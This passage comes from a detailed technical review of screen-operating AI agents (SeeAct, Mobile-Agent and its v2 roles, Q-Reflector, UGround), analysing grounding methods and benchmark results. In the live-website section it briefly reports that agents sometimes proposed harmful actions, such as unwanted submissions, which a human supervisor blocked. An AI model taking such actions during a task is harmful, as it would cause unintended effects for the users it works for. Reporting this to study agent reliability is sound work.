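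Splitting the candidates into groups also caused errors. In *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025) reran SeeAct on 90 of the tasks with newer models and scored each stage. With GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the plan identified the right element 70.2% of the time, and grounding gave the right triplet 62.9% of the time in the group that contained it. The final answer was right only 48.8% of the time. SeeAct asks the model the same question for each group and keeps the first answer other than "none", so it chooses a plausible wrong button in an early group over the right one in a later group. When Röder and colleagues had a model compare the answers instead, final accuracy rose to 54.3%.

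In another test, GPT-4o saw the list of candidates before it decided what to do. This made it better at identifying the right element within a group. But because it couldn't see the other groups, it found something to click in 3.3 of the five groups on average, and the final score fell to 51.0%.

### Ninety tasks on live sites

Zheng and colleagues also connected the agents to a real browser and gave them 90 tasks on live websites. A person watched every step, closed pop-up advertisements, prevented logins and final submissions such as orders, and judged whether each task succeeded. Supervision was necessary because the agents sometimes proposed harmful actions. The task counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

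| Agent | Tasks completed | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with a person pointing (oracle) | 46 | 51.1% |
| SeeAct with textual choices | 34 | 37.8% |
| MindAct with GPT-4, text only | 12 | 13.3% |
| MindAct with fine-tuned FLAN-T5 | 8 | 8.9% |

Surprisingly, FLAN-T5 had higher step success than SeeAct on two of the three offline test sets but completed less than a quarter as many tasks in the live test. It had learned from recordings of people who made no mistakes, which prepared it poorly for pages it reached through its own mistakes. Some of SeeAct's lead in the live test may come from its somewhat larger action space, which included commands for pressing Enter and for stopping, while the MindAct agents could only click, type and select.

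The paper's title overstates the results a little by using the phrase "generalist web agent". Perfect grounding, with a person doing all the pointing, would have raised the number of tasks SeeAct completed from 34 to 46. The other 44, nearly half of the total, mostly needed better decisions.

### Why the live score was eleven times the offline score

Zheng and colleagues also scored whole tasks by strict offline matching. SeeAct with textual choices succeeded on 3 of 90 tasks (3.3%) by this measure, compared with 37.8% on live websites.

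The offline figure is easier to explain. With independent errors and 40% of steps right, a task of 7.6 steps (the average for the new-task set) succeeds with probability 0.4⁷·⁶ ≈ 0.1%. That is well below 3.3%, but the average length is misleading here. Of the 90 live tasks, 37 were short, 35 medium and 18 long. Suppose they took three, six and ten steps. Then the expected number of successes is

37 × 0.4³ + 35 × 0.4⁶ + 18 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 2.5 tasks

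or 2.8% of the 90. So the offline score is about what one would expect from independent errors, with nearly all the successes among the short tasks.

By the same calculation, each step would have to be right about 82% of the time for 34 tasks to succeed in the live test. That is about twice the offline rate of 40%, so the two tests must measure different things.

One difference is that a recording leaves out other valid routes. In a task about natural products, the person who recorded it had clicked "More" and then "Natural products database". GPT-4V found a link on the first page that led to the same place, but the offline test marked it wrong. Deng and colleagues had warned of such false failures when they released Mind2Web.

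Röder and colleagues put a number on this. They went through the errors that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, made in their version of SeeAct on the new-site tasks:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Reasonable action that differed from the recording | 39.2% |
| Filters applied differently or in another order | 11.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 21.5% |
| Confusion between similar elements | 20.3% |
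| Suspected mistake in the recorded task | 7.6% |

So about half of the "errors" were acceptable. If the same held for SeeAct with GPT-4V, its real step success rate would be nearer 70% than 40%, and the calculation above would predict about 17 completed tasks. That would explain roughly half of the jump from 3 to 34. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the two models' errors were acceptable equally often.

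Recovery from mistakes probably explains much of the remaining gap between online and offline results. In one online example, a form rejected a phone number, and GPT-4V proposed correcting it before moving on to the address. In offline evaluation, every step starts from the recorded history, which contains no mistakes to repair, and one wrong step fails the whole task.

In the first version of the paper, which used 50 live tasks, SeeAct with textual choices scored 8% offline when every step had to match, 22% offline when one wrong step was allowed, and 26% live.

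### Why the numbers failed here

Numbering the elements had raised the number of tasks AppAgent completed from 1 to 22, but on web pages, numbered labels did worse than a plain text list. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 of the labelling errors. In 54%, the element GPT-4V had described had no label, and the model made one up, although the prompt told it not to. In the other 46%, the element had a label but the model gave a different one, often a neighbouring element's (for example, 10 instead of 11).

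They blame GPT-4V's weak grasp of fine detail and relative position, which matters more on a crowded web page than in a photograph or on a phone screen. A test by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, supports this. They gave GPT-4V 112 screenshots with numbered boxes and simple instructions such as clicking on "settings". It chose the correct box 91% of the time when there were fewer than ten boxes, 69% with ten to forty, and 62% with more than forty. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) likewise reports that numbered overlays work well when a page has only a few clickable elements.

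But SeeAct showed the candidates in groups of up to 17 rather than hundreds at once. That puts it in Lu and colleagues' middle range, yet its labels did far worse than 69%. The grouping is a likely cause. "Find Your Truck" can have a number in only one of three images, and in the other two the correct answer is that the target has no label. SeeAct therefore gave GPT-4V at least two chances per step to invent a number. AppAgent numbered every interactive element in the UI tree at once, so its model rarely faced a target without a label.

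On new tasks, the model chose the right label for about a third of its good decisions. If 54% of the failures were invented labels, and the model would otherwise have pointed correctly in those cases, the share would have been about 69%. The same calculation gives 64% for new sites and 71% for new domains. All three are close to the 69% that Lu and colleagues measured with a similar number of boxes when the target always had one. The match is partly luck, because the ranker had left out some targets, and no label could have been correct for those steps. Still, missing labels seem to account for about half of the failures.

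SeeAct's labels also had no accompanying text. When Lu and colleagues added a list giving the wording or a short description of each numbered element, GPT-4V's overall accuracy in their test rose from 70.5% to 93.8%, and on the most crowded screens from 62% to 90%. They then tested the combination on Mind2Web, using software that found the elements from the screenshot alone. GPT-4V got 39.4% of steps right on new tasks, 36.5% on new sites and 42.0% in new domains. These scores match or slightly exceed those of SeeAct's textual choices and are far above those of its labels without text.

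This is the best evidence that density isn't the whole explanation, because the numbered labels worked with the same model and benchmark. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because Lu and colleagues added the text, numbered everything their software detected instead of a ranked selection, and dropped a few test samples with faulty boxes.

Results from *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of 910 tasks on working copies of three kinds of website, also suggest that crowding alone doesn't explain why labels fail. GPT-4V completed 15.05% of tasks with a screenshot and a structured text description of the page, and 16.37% with numbered labels and a matching text list. The score rose on the classified-ads site (8.12% to 9.83%) and the discussion forum (12.38% to 17.14%), where small pictures sit close together, and fell slightly on the shopping site.

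Labels can also work on live pages. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), released in the same month as SeeAct, needs no ranker. It draws a number on most of the interactive elements in view and also gives GPT-4V their text. It completed 30% of SeeAct's first 50 live tasks, against SeeAct's 26%, a difference of two tasks, so the two methods were about even. WebVoyager had a weakness similar to AppAgent's, sometimes mistaking the days on a calendar for its own labels.

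The comparison with AppAgent is harder to settle. AppAgent's numbers, like SeeAct's, came without a text list, and they still helped a great deal. But they were compared with raw coordinates, which GPT-4V could hardly produce, while SeeAct's labels were compared with a text list. AppAgent also worked in running apps, where it could try again after a wrong tap. Zheng and colleagues tested their labels only offline, with no chance to recover from a wrong number. Nobody ran the two labelling schemes on the same screens, so the published results can't separate the effect of the phone's simpler layout from that of the more forgiving test.

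Later designers mostly kept the numbered labels and added text. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for website-building models, gives its agent a numbered screenshot and a text list of the numbered elements. The agent can also view the screenshot without the labels, in case they cover something it needs to see. In SeeAct-V, the Ohio State researchers instead left the pointing to a separately trained model.

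## January to June 2024: Mobile-Agent goes from one agent to three

To find their targets on the screen, AppAgent needed Android's XML file and SeeAct needed the page's HTML. In January 2024, researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University and the Chinese technology company Alibaba released a phone agent that found everything in the screenshot. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mobile-Agent* that an agent often has no permission to read the underlying files. In June, they divided the work of the single GPT-4V agent among three roles, and the new system completed far more tasks. It is harder to tell whether the division caused the improvement, because the way the system read the screen changed at the same time.

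### Finding the target in a screenshot

In Mobile-Agent, GPT-4V decides what to do and separate tools work out where. To open the chat with Maria, the agent asks to click the text "Maria", and text-recognition software searches the screenshot for that word. What follows depends on the number of matches:

- With no match, the program tells the agent to choose different text or a different action. This happens when GPT-4V asks for words that aren't on the screen.
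- With one match, the program taps the centre of the box around the text.
- With a few matches, it cuts each one out of the screenshot with some of its surroundings, draws a box around the text, and has GPT-4V choose among the cut-outs. With many, it asks the agent for different text.

Icons have no words to search for, so the agent describes the one it wants by color and shape. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a short text prompt, receives the prompt "icon" and returns every icon on the screen. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a description, compares each icon with the agent's description, and the program taps the best match. Because this method relies on appearance, it can find a send arrow even if the UI tree lists it only as a nameless rectangle. Identical icons, like the hearts under each post in a feed, are harder to tell apart, so the agent also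 gives a rough position, such as bottom right, to make mistakes less likely.

Besides these two kinds of click, the agent has six other operations: open an app by name, type text, scroll the page up or down, go back, return to the home screen and stop.

At each step GPT-4V receives the user's instruction, the history of operations and the current screenshot. Its answer has three parts, in a format borrowed from ReAct, a prompting method in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. With Maria's chat open and the message typed, the answer might be:

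| Part | Model's output |
|---|---|
| Observation | The message is in the text box, but it does not appear in the conversation. |
| Thought | I need to send it by clicking the arrow next to the text box. |
| Action | Click the icon (blue arrow, bottom right) |

Mobile-Agent also uses what Wang and colleagues call self-reflection, an extra instruction to the same model in two situations. If an action leaves the screen unchanged or leads to a wrong page, the agent must try something else. Before the agent ends a task, it must compare the user's instruction with the history and the current screen, and continue if anything is missing. This second check is meant to catch errors like leaving a message typed but unsent.

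### Mobile-Eval and its 33 instructions

Wang and colleagues wrote their own test, Mobile-Eval, with three instructions for each of ten common apps and three more that each involve two apps. The first instruction in each set is simple, the second adds requirements, and the third is vague about which app to use or what to do in it.

| Level | Example | Completed | Success rate | Average steps, agent and person |
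|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Create a note | 10 of 11 | 91% | 4.9 and 4.2 |
| Added requirements | Create a note, write a given sentence and save it | 9 of 11 | 82% | 7.9 and 6.3 |
| Vague | Find an app and record a meeting at 3 pm | 9 of 11 | 82% | 7.5 and 6.2 |

The difference between the levels is a single task. Overall, the agent completed 28 of 33 instructions, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 69% to 93%, too wide to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 90% one. The test included no other agent for comparison.

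The step-by-step results show that Mobile-Agent could recover from mistakes. It made at least one wrong or useless move in 13 of the 33 runs, but still finished the task in eight of those 13. An offline test would have failed those eight runs. In one of them, a vague request for a basketball result, fewer than half of the agent's eight steps were correct.

A different group soon measured a much lower score for Mobile-Agent. In *MobileAgentBench*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) ran five agents on 100 tasks in ten small open-source apps and used software to judge the outcome. Mobile-Agent completed 26 tasks, while AppAgent, which explored the apps beforehand, completed 40.

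MobileAgentBench's step limit probably explains little of the fall from 85% to 26%. The benchmark ends a run after twice the minimum number of steps, so a one-step task allows only one extra step. But only one of the 28 successful runs on Mobile-Eval took more than twice as many steps as a person, using ten steps to download Instagram where a person needed four. The difference in apps is a more likely explanation, since those in Mobile-Eval were much better known.

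Mobile-Eval also soon became too easy to be useful. By June, the second version of Mobile-Agent scored 99% on it, and the team wrote a new test.

### Remembering progress and carrying information

*Mobile-Agent-v2* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses two problems that get worse as tasks get longer: keeping track of what the agent has already done, and carrying information from one screen to another. To write a note about a basketball game, for instance, the agent needs a score it saw several screens ago in a different app. A single agent has to find both its past progress and the information it needs in a growing history of screenshots and text.

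They found some support for this diagnosis in the failed English-language tasks of their new test. The first version's mistakes came mostly in the last part of a task, while the second version's had no obvious pattern. This is suggestive at best, because there were only 18 failed tasks for the first version and 10 for the second.

Mobile-Agent-v2 begins each step by reading the screen:

*P*ₜ = VPM(*S*ₜ)

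Here *S*ₜ is the screenshot at step *t*, and VPM is the visual perception module, a set of tools that recognise text, find icons and describe each icon in words. Its output *P*ₜ is a list of everything found, with coordinates. The first version used similar tools only after GPT-4V had chosen an action. In v2 the model receives the list before choosing, and can copy a pair of coordinates straight into a tap action. AppAgent had performed very poorly with raw coordinates, but there GPT-4V had to estimate them from the picture.

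Four further rules describe the three agents and the memory:

- *TP*ₜ = PA(*Ins*, *O*ₜ₋₁, *TP*ₜ₋₁, *FC*ₜ₋₁)
- *O*ₜ = DA(*Ins*, *TP*ₜ, *FC*ₜ₋₁, *R*ₜ₋₁, *S*ₜ, *P*ₜ)
- *FC*ₜ = DA(*Ins*, *FC*ₜ₋₁, *S*ₜ, *P*ₜ)
- *R*ₜ = RA(*Ins*, *FC*ₜ, *O*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *S*ₜ₊₁, *P*ₜ₊₁)

*Ins* is the user's instruction and *O*ₜ is the operation at step *t*. *TP*ₜ is the task progress, a short text listing what the agent has finished. *FC*ₜ is the focus content, the notes in the memory unit, and *R*ₜ is the verdict on the operation. PA, DA and RA are the planning, decision and reflection agents. (The published second rule has *TP*ₜ₋₁ in place of *TP*ₜ. That looks like a slip, because the planning agent updates the progress before the decision agent acts.)

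The planning agent turns the last operation and the old summary into a new summary. The decision agent reads the summary, the notes, the reflection agent's last verdict and the current screen, then chooses an operation. It also adds to the notes anything on the screen that the task will need later. The reflection agent compares the screens before and after the operation, and is the only one of the three that sees two screenshots.

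"Planning agent" is an odd name for the first role, because it is prompted to summarize completed work and not to state the purpose of any operation. The decision agent chooses both the next step and where to tap, so the two roles are not a planner and an executor. The planning agent doesn't need screenshots, so it runs on text-only GPT-4, while the other two agents use GPT-4V.

### From the weather app to a note

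One test instruction was to check today's weather and then write a note on what to wear. The run below follows the rules above, with invented details and one deliberate mistake.

| Step | Screen | Task progress | Operation | Notes after the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home screen | None | Open the weather app | Empty | Correct |
| 2 | Today's weather | Opened the weather app | Return to the home screen | 12°C, rain | Correct |
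| 3 | Home screen | Checked the weather | Open Notes | 12°C, rain | Correct |
| 4 | List of notes | Checked the weather, opened Notes | Tap just beside the "+" | 12°C, rain | Ineffective |
| 5 | List of notes | Unchanged | Tap the "+" | 12°C, rain | Correct |
| 6 | Blank note | Created a note | Type "Cold and wet: take a coat and an umbrella" | 12°C, rain | Correct |
| 7 | Written note | Wrote the clothing advice | Stop | | |

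By step 6, the weather page has been off the screen for four steps, and the decision agent doesn't receive earlier screenshots. It can write the advice only because the temperature and the rain were saved in step 2.

The reflection agent judges each operation as erroneous, ineffective or correct. An erroneous operation leads to a wrong page, such as a chat with somebody other than Maria, and the program goes back to the previous page. An ineffective operation changes nothing, so the program tries again from the same page. A correct operation does what the decision agent expected. Only correct operations enter the history, which is meant to stop the agent from repeating failed ones. The decision agent still receives the latest verdict at the next step.

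Going back fixes a navigation mistake, but it can't recall a message the agent has sent to the wrong person. The reflection agent also judges one operation at a time. None of the three agents repeats the first version's final check of the whole instruction, and the decision agent alone decides when to stop.

### The 88-instruction test

The new test had 44 English instructions on an Android phone and 44 Chinese ones on a phone with Huawei's HarmonyOS. Half were basic and half were advanced, and the advanced ones required some experience with the app. Both versions of Mobile-Agent used GPT-4V to operate running phones. In a third condition, people wrote hints for the instructions that v2 had failed.

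| Instructions | Mobile-Agent | Mobile-Agent-v2 | v2 with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, basic | 18 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| English, advanced | 8 of 22 | 14 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Chinese, basic | 8 of 22 | 19 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Chinese, advanced | 4 of 22 | 13 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| All | 38 of 88 | 66 of 88 | 81 of 88 |

Across both languages, Mobile-Agent-v2 completed 39 of 44 basic instructions and 27 of 44 advanced ones, compared with 26 and 12 for the first version. The total gain of 28 instructions out of 88 is too large to be due to chance.

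Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 27% in English, but their table shows a gain of 18 percentage points. Mobile-Agent-v2 completed 34 of the 44 English instructions, and the first version completed 26. The gain was 27 points only on the advanced English instructions, where the number completed rose from 8 to 14 of 22. With only 44 instructions, the 18-point difference could be due to chance.

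Most of the improvement was in Chinese, which accounted for 20 of the 28 extra tasks.

With hints, v2 completed 15 of the 22 instructions it had failed, including all five basic ones. Only failed instructions received a hint, so the score could not fall. Still, the result suggests that many failures came from not knowing how an app worked, as they had for AppAgent, which did best with a hand-written document. Mobile-Agent-E, a 2025 successor, is designed to collect such knowledge itself.

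### Removing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues then removed the roles and the memory one by one. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Version of Mobile-Agent-v2 | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39 (88.6%) | 27 (61.4%) |
| Without reflection | 38 (86.4%) | 24 (54.5%) |
| Without memory | 34 (77.3%) | 20 (45.5%) |
| Without planning | 26 (59.1%) | 13 (29.5%) |

Reflection made a difference of four tasks in 88, which could be due to chance. This is surprising, because reflection is the part of the design that most resembles human caution. GPT-4V may often have inferred from an unchanged screen that its tap had missed, even without the reflection step.

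Memory mattered more, and it helped with single-app tasks as well as the two-app tasks its designers had in mind. Eight of the 88 instructions involved two apps, and the complete system finished seven of them. Without the memory, the system completed 12 fewer tasks, so at least five of the lost tasks must have been in a single app. Some single-app tasks also involve carrying information, such as writing down the phone's battery level in a note. Wang and colleagues also saw the agent store the positions of important buttons and reuse them later.

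Removing the planning agent did by far the most damage. It reduced v2 to 26 basic and 13 advanced tasks, nearly the same as the first version's 26 and 12.

### More agents, or a better view of the screen?

The progress summary probably didn't produce the whole gain, even though this last result implies that it did. The version without planning still had its notes, its reflection agent and the new list of screen contents, and it would be strange if these together added only one completed task. The remaining prompts were probably written to work with a summary. If so, removing it would break v2, and the result would not fairly show what the other parts can do. The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of the new list, because no version kept the three roles while reading the screen the old way.

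There are several signs that the list mattered. GPT-4V is weaker in Chinese, and in the first version it had to reproduce a button's text accurately enough for the text-recognition software to find it. In v2 it could pick from a list of text the software had already read, which would explain why the gain was so much larger in Chinese. However, the Chinese tasks also ran on a different operating system with different apps, so language isn't the only possible explanation. Lu and colleagues' OmniParser test had also shown that GPT-4V did much better when given a text list of the elements on the screen.

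Wang and colleagues also turned the steps of selected tasks into separate one-step tasks, which leave almost no progress to track and nothing to remember. GPT-4V alone got 2.7% of the basic steps right, and GPT-4V inside the v2 framework got 92.7%. Most of that difference must come from locating things on the screen. It doesn't show that v2 improved on the first version, which also had locating tools. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of GPT-4V, the same framework got only 38.2%, so dividing the work into roles didn't remove the need for a capable backbone model.

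In October 2024, *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) independently tested both versions on the same newer model, GPT-4o. The test had 300 tasks within single apps and 40 that involved more than one app. An automatic judge scored the runs, and its scores agreed well with those of human judges.

| Measure | Mobile-Agent | Mobile-Agent-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| English single-app tasks | 58 of 150 (38.7%) | 65 of 150 (43.3%) |
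| Chinese single-app tasks | 36 of 150 (24.0%) | 66 of 150 (44.0%) |
| Tasks across apps | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 4 of 40 (10.0%) |
| Time per step, English | 27.1 seconds | 56.1 seconds |
| Model cost per step, English | $0.053 | $0.067 |

As in the original test, the gain was large in Chinese and small in English. Both versions still almost always failed at tasks that required moving between apps, which the memory unit was supposed to make easier. Wang and colleagues had reported a rise from four to seven successes on their eight two-app instructions, but many of Chen and colleagues' tasks were longer, and some involved three apps.

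The second version also stopped too early more often in English. It declared 87 of the 150 tasks finished and was wrong about 29 of those, while the first version declared 55 finished and was wrong about six. The missing final check may be the reason. In Chinese, a smaller share of the second version's declarations was wrong, 23 of 69 compared with 18 of 41 for the first.

Chen and colleagues also tested M3A, an agent that receives both a marked-up screenshot and Android's structured data. It completed 54.4% of the single-app tasks. Mobile-Agent-v2, which doesn't use the structured data even where it exists, completed 43.7% and took about three times as long per step in English. AppAgent, which had no exploration phase in these tests, completed 29.4%, close to the first Mobile-Agent's 31.4%. Its lead on MobileAgentBench may therefore have come from having explored the apps.

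The decision agent no longer receives old screenshots, but its context is still long. Its published prompt lists every earlier thought and operation that counted as correct, plus the progress summary. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 11,200 prompt tokens per step in English. If the summary helps, it is probably because it states what the agent has finished rather than because it shortens the prompt.

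In Mobile-Agent-v2, an agent is a prompt with its own inputs, and two of the three prompts go to the same model. A single agent could write a progress summary and notes as part of each answer, and AppAgent already produced such a summary. Nobody tested the effect of using three agents instead of one by comparing v2 with a one-agent version that received the same screen list and kept the same records.

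A later experiment on websites comes closer to a direct comparison. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model doing the whole job and with planning and acting split into separate roles, then added a memory.

| Backbone | One model | Planner and actor | With memory added |
|---|---|---|---|
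| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3% | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 44.2% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0% | 40.7% | 43.6% |

Splitting the job more than doubled GPT-4o's success rate but added less than five percentage points to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three models when working alone. Perhaps a more capable model gains less from dividing the work because it can keep track of the goal while handling the details. When Wu and colleagues varied the size of one component at a time, success rose fastest with the size of the planner and slowest with that of the memory manager. Their planner has a bigger job than the one in Mobile-Agent-v2, which doesn't choose what to do next.

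The number of agents is therefore the least convincing explanation for v2's results. The record of progress is the best-supported one, and better screen reading probably accounts for much of v2's performance in Chinese. Even so, Mobile-Agent-v3 kept the division into roles in 2025, and *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) describes a planner, an executor, a reflector and a notetaker that gather training data for a model that can also work alone.

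### Training a model to reflect

Wang and colleagues reported that the reflection agent was right in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the group of tasks. Those figures overstate its ability, because most operations were correct and an agent that approved everything would also have scored well. In the basic tasks in popular Chinese apps, 94.0% of decisions were correct and the reflection agent was right 92.5% of the time, so approving everything would have done slightly better. The same is true of four of the 12 groups.

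A fairer test measures how often useful steps are rejected separately from how often bad ones are approved. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,082 actions by phone agents on AndroidWorld tasks, each with a human-checked label. An action counted as valid only if it had its intended effect and helped with the task. For example, opening a time picker to set an alarm is valid, even though the alarm isn't set yet.

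| Model acting as reflector | Valid steps approved | Bad steps caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.4% | 95.1% | 70.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.5% | 94.5% | 76.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 92.3% | 57.8% | 77.4% |
| Q-Reflector | 86.8% | 76.1% | 82.2% |

GPT-5.2 caught nearly every bad step but rejected almost half of the good ones, so an agent that followed its judgments would often abandon useful work. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model trained to operate screens, too often accepted bad steps.

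Q-Reflector is a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, further trained on 880 labeled actions. It receives the task, the action, up to five earlier actions and the two screenshots. Before giving a verdict, it writes down what had to be true for the action to work and what the action should change. For example, scrolling through a settings menu should reveal new entries. It then checks the second screenshot for that change and judges whether it helps with the task. Writing the expectation first is meant to keep the model from accepting any visible change as success. However, the model receives both screenshots at the start, so it can base its expectation on what the second one shows.

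In the first stage of training, the model imitated answers that people had reviewed. This alone brought the average of its approval and detection rates to 81.1%, compared with 81.5% for the finished model. The later stages, which included rewards that penalised rejecting a good step most heavily, mainly shifted the balance from catching errors toward approving useful steps.

Guo and colleagues also connected their reflector, Q-Reflector, to two small phone agents and ran them on 117 tasks from the benchmark MobileWorld. When the reflector gives a negative verdict, the acting model's next prompt includes a short explanation. With GUI-Owl-1.5-8B choosing the actions, the agent completed 34 tasks without a separate reflector and 54 with Q-Reflector. With MAI-UI-8B, the number rose from 25 to 42.

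Much of this gain didn't depend on the special training. When GUI-Owl judged its own actions in a separate call, it completed 49 tasks, and MAI-UI completed 36 in its better configuration. The trained reflector added five and six tasks to those totals, respectively. GPT-5.2 raised GUI-Owl's total to 50 despite its false alarms. The extra calls to Q-Reflector increased input tokens per task by 64% for GUI-Owl and 38% for MAI-UI.

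These gains are much larger than the four extra tasks that Mobile-Agent-v2 completed with reflection. The acting models here finished fewer than a third of their tasks unaided, so there were more mistakes to catch. In one recorded example, the task was to set the screen brightness to its minimum, and GUI-Owl dragged the settings menu in the wrong direction. Without a reflector, it repeated the same drag seven times and finished at step 15, whereas with Q-Reflector it reversed direction on the next step and finished at step 7.

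Other papers also suggest that reflection helps. *MobileUse* (2025), which checks single actions, longer stretches and the finished task, reports a 62.9% success rate on AndroidWorld, compared with 35.0% for the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B working as a single agent. The two differ in more than reflection, however. On desktop computers, *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) splits the check into noticing what changed and judging whether the action worked, and finds that task success rises with the reflector's accuracy.

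*Coati* (2026), which describes a phone agent that hands more of the work to ordinary software, objects that this kind of reflection relies on a model to judge a model's own progress. Human-checked labels make that less circular for Q-Reflector, but a screenshot still can't confirm everything. If a save button gives no visible response, a reflector has to guess whether the tap arrived, while software with access to the phone's event log can detect it.

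## October 2024: a separate model learns to find the target on the screen

Even with its best method, SeeAct failed to locate the right element on the page for between a third and a half of GPT-4V's good decisions. In October 2024 the same Ohio State group, working with the company Orby AI, gave this task to a smaller model trained only to locate elements on the screen. In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this model UGround and the agent built around it SeeAct-V. The agent gets a screenshot, with no HTML or UI tree, and clicks at pixel coordinates.

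### A description goes in and a point comes out

As in SeeAct, the backbone plans from the screenshot. It writes an action, a description of the target and any text to type. To find the cheapest 4k monitor, it might write "Type", "The search bar at the top of the page" and "4k monitor". The program puts the description into a fixed question about pixel coordinates and sends it to UGround with the same screenshot. UGround returns (556, 26), and the program clicks there and types.

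SeeAct could click only elements on its ranker's list, and Mobile-Agent could tap only icons that its off-the-shelf detector had found. UGround returns a point on the screen instead of choosing from a list, so it can target elements that a ranker or detector would have missed. But the point can land in the empty space between two buttons, an error that a list prevents.

### From a menu button to a training pair

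Gou and colleagues trained UGround on triplets of a screenshot, a description of an element on it, and that element's coordinates. Such triplets are easy to collect from web pages, because a browser has both the page's image and its code, including each element's exact rectangle. The training data therefore relied heavily on HTML, although the model itself does not take HTML as input.

They rendered about 700,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and took 773,000 screenshots. About a third had the proportions of a phone screen, which made some sites show their mobile versions. These screenshots yielded 9 million elements.

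The descriptions took more work. A planner might refer to a button by its appearance ("hollow heart button"), its position ("button below the Pokémon shirt") or its function, and Gou and colleagues wanted UGround to handle all three. Their slides about the project show how they built a description of a menu button. The coordinates below are invented.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| HTML of the element | A button with the accessibility label "menu" |
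| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, an open multimodal model, describes a picture of it | Several sentences about a "hamburger menu" icon |
| Llama-3-8B, an open text model, shortens this | "three-line menu icon" |
| Hand-written rules add a position | "at the top left corner of the page" |
| Training answer | (36, 32), the centre of a rectangle from (16, 12) to (56, 52) |

Once the model is trained, a planner working on an unfamiliar site might ask it to find "the menu button with three lines, top left". If that site's button filled the same rectangle, an answer of (41, 29) would be correct, because any point inside the rectangle counts.

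Only about 11% of the elements needed a model-written description. For the rest, the program used each element's own text or a label from the HTML. To reduce repetition, it kept 1,000 of the 13,000 occurrences of the label "Next".

Gou and colleagues then added several existing datasets and 408,000 web elements described by GPT-4o, bringing the total to 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots. Only about 1% of the elements came from Android, and none came from desktop software. They expected that buttons and menus would look similar enough across platforms for a model trained on the web to work on the others.

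### Fitting a whole screen into the model

UGround has 7 billion parameters and uses the design of LLaVA-NeXT, in which an image encoder turns the picture into tokens for a language model. It outputs coordinates as ordinary digits. LLaVA-NeXT accepted images of at most 772 pixels a side, too coarse for small links. UGround divides a screenshot into up to 36 squares of 224 × 224 pixels, the size its encoder accepts. Six rows of six cover 1,344 × 1,344 pixels, and nine rows of four cover an upright phone screen of 896 × 2,016. A special token marks the end of each row to give the language model the image's shape.

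The flexible shape helped more than the extra pixels. In versions trained only on the main web data, enlarging the fixed square from 448 to 1,344 pixels a side raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.2%, and letting the shape vary raised it further to 76.9%.

Gou and colleagues later used the same data to train models based on Alibaba's newer Qwen2-VL. They call these UGround-V1.

### Pointing at one element

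ScreenSpot, a benchmark of 1,272 one-step instructions on phone, desktop and web screenshots, tests only grounding. Gou and colleagues ran it once with the original instructions, such as "close", and once with descriptions of the target that GPT-4o wrote from those instructions. They mainly compared their model with SeeClick, the strongest earlier model of this kind.

| Model doing the pointing | Original instruction | GPT-4o's description |
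|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | |
| SeeClick | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| UGround | 73.3% | 81.4% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 86.3% | 84.0% |
| UGround-V1-72B | 89.4% | 84.5% |

Training on web data largely worked. Given the original instructions, UGround found 63.6% of desktop icons and widgets, compared with 30.0% for SeeClick, even though UGround had not trained on any desktop screenshots.

Both the new data and the model design improved accuracy. Training SeeClick's base model on the new web data raised accuracy with GPT-4o's descriptions from 52.3% to 62.4%. Switching to UGround's design raised it to 76.9%, and adding the other datasets brought it to 81.4%. The gains shrank after the first 100,000 screenshots, so much less data would have produced most of the improvement.

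GPT-4o's descriptions raised the original UGround's score by eight points but lowered the largest V1 model's by five. A model that can interpret "close" by itself doesn't need the paraphrase, and the planner's mistakes can mislead it, though a better planner makes fewer of them. On a revised version of the benchmark, *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) found that UGround-V1-7B's score rose, without retraining, from 88.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions to 92.1% with those of o4-mini, a later OpenAI model.

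### Inside a working agent

Gou and colleagues also tested SeeAct-V on five agent benchmarks. GPT-4 does the planning for every result in the table below, and the earlier methods all receive some structured or detected data about the screen.

| Test | What it measures | Earlier method | SeeAct-V with UGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal-Mind2Web (web, offline) | Correct elements | 42.3% | 44.8% |
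| AndroidControl (phone, offline) | Correct steps | 42.1% | 46.2% |
| OmniACT (desktop and web, offline) | Score for a short script of actions | 17.0 | 31.1 |
| Mind2Web-Live (web, online) | Completed tasks | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| AndroidWorld (phone, online) | Completed tasks | 30.6% | 31.0% |

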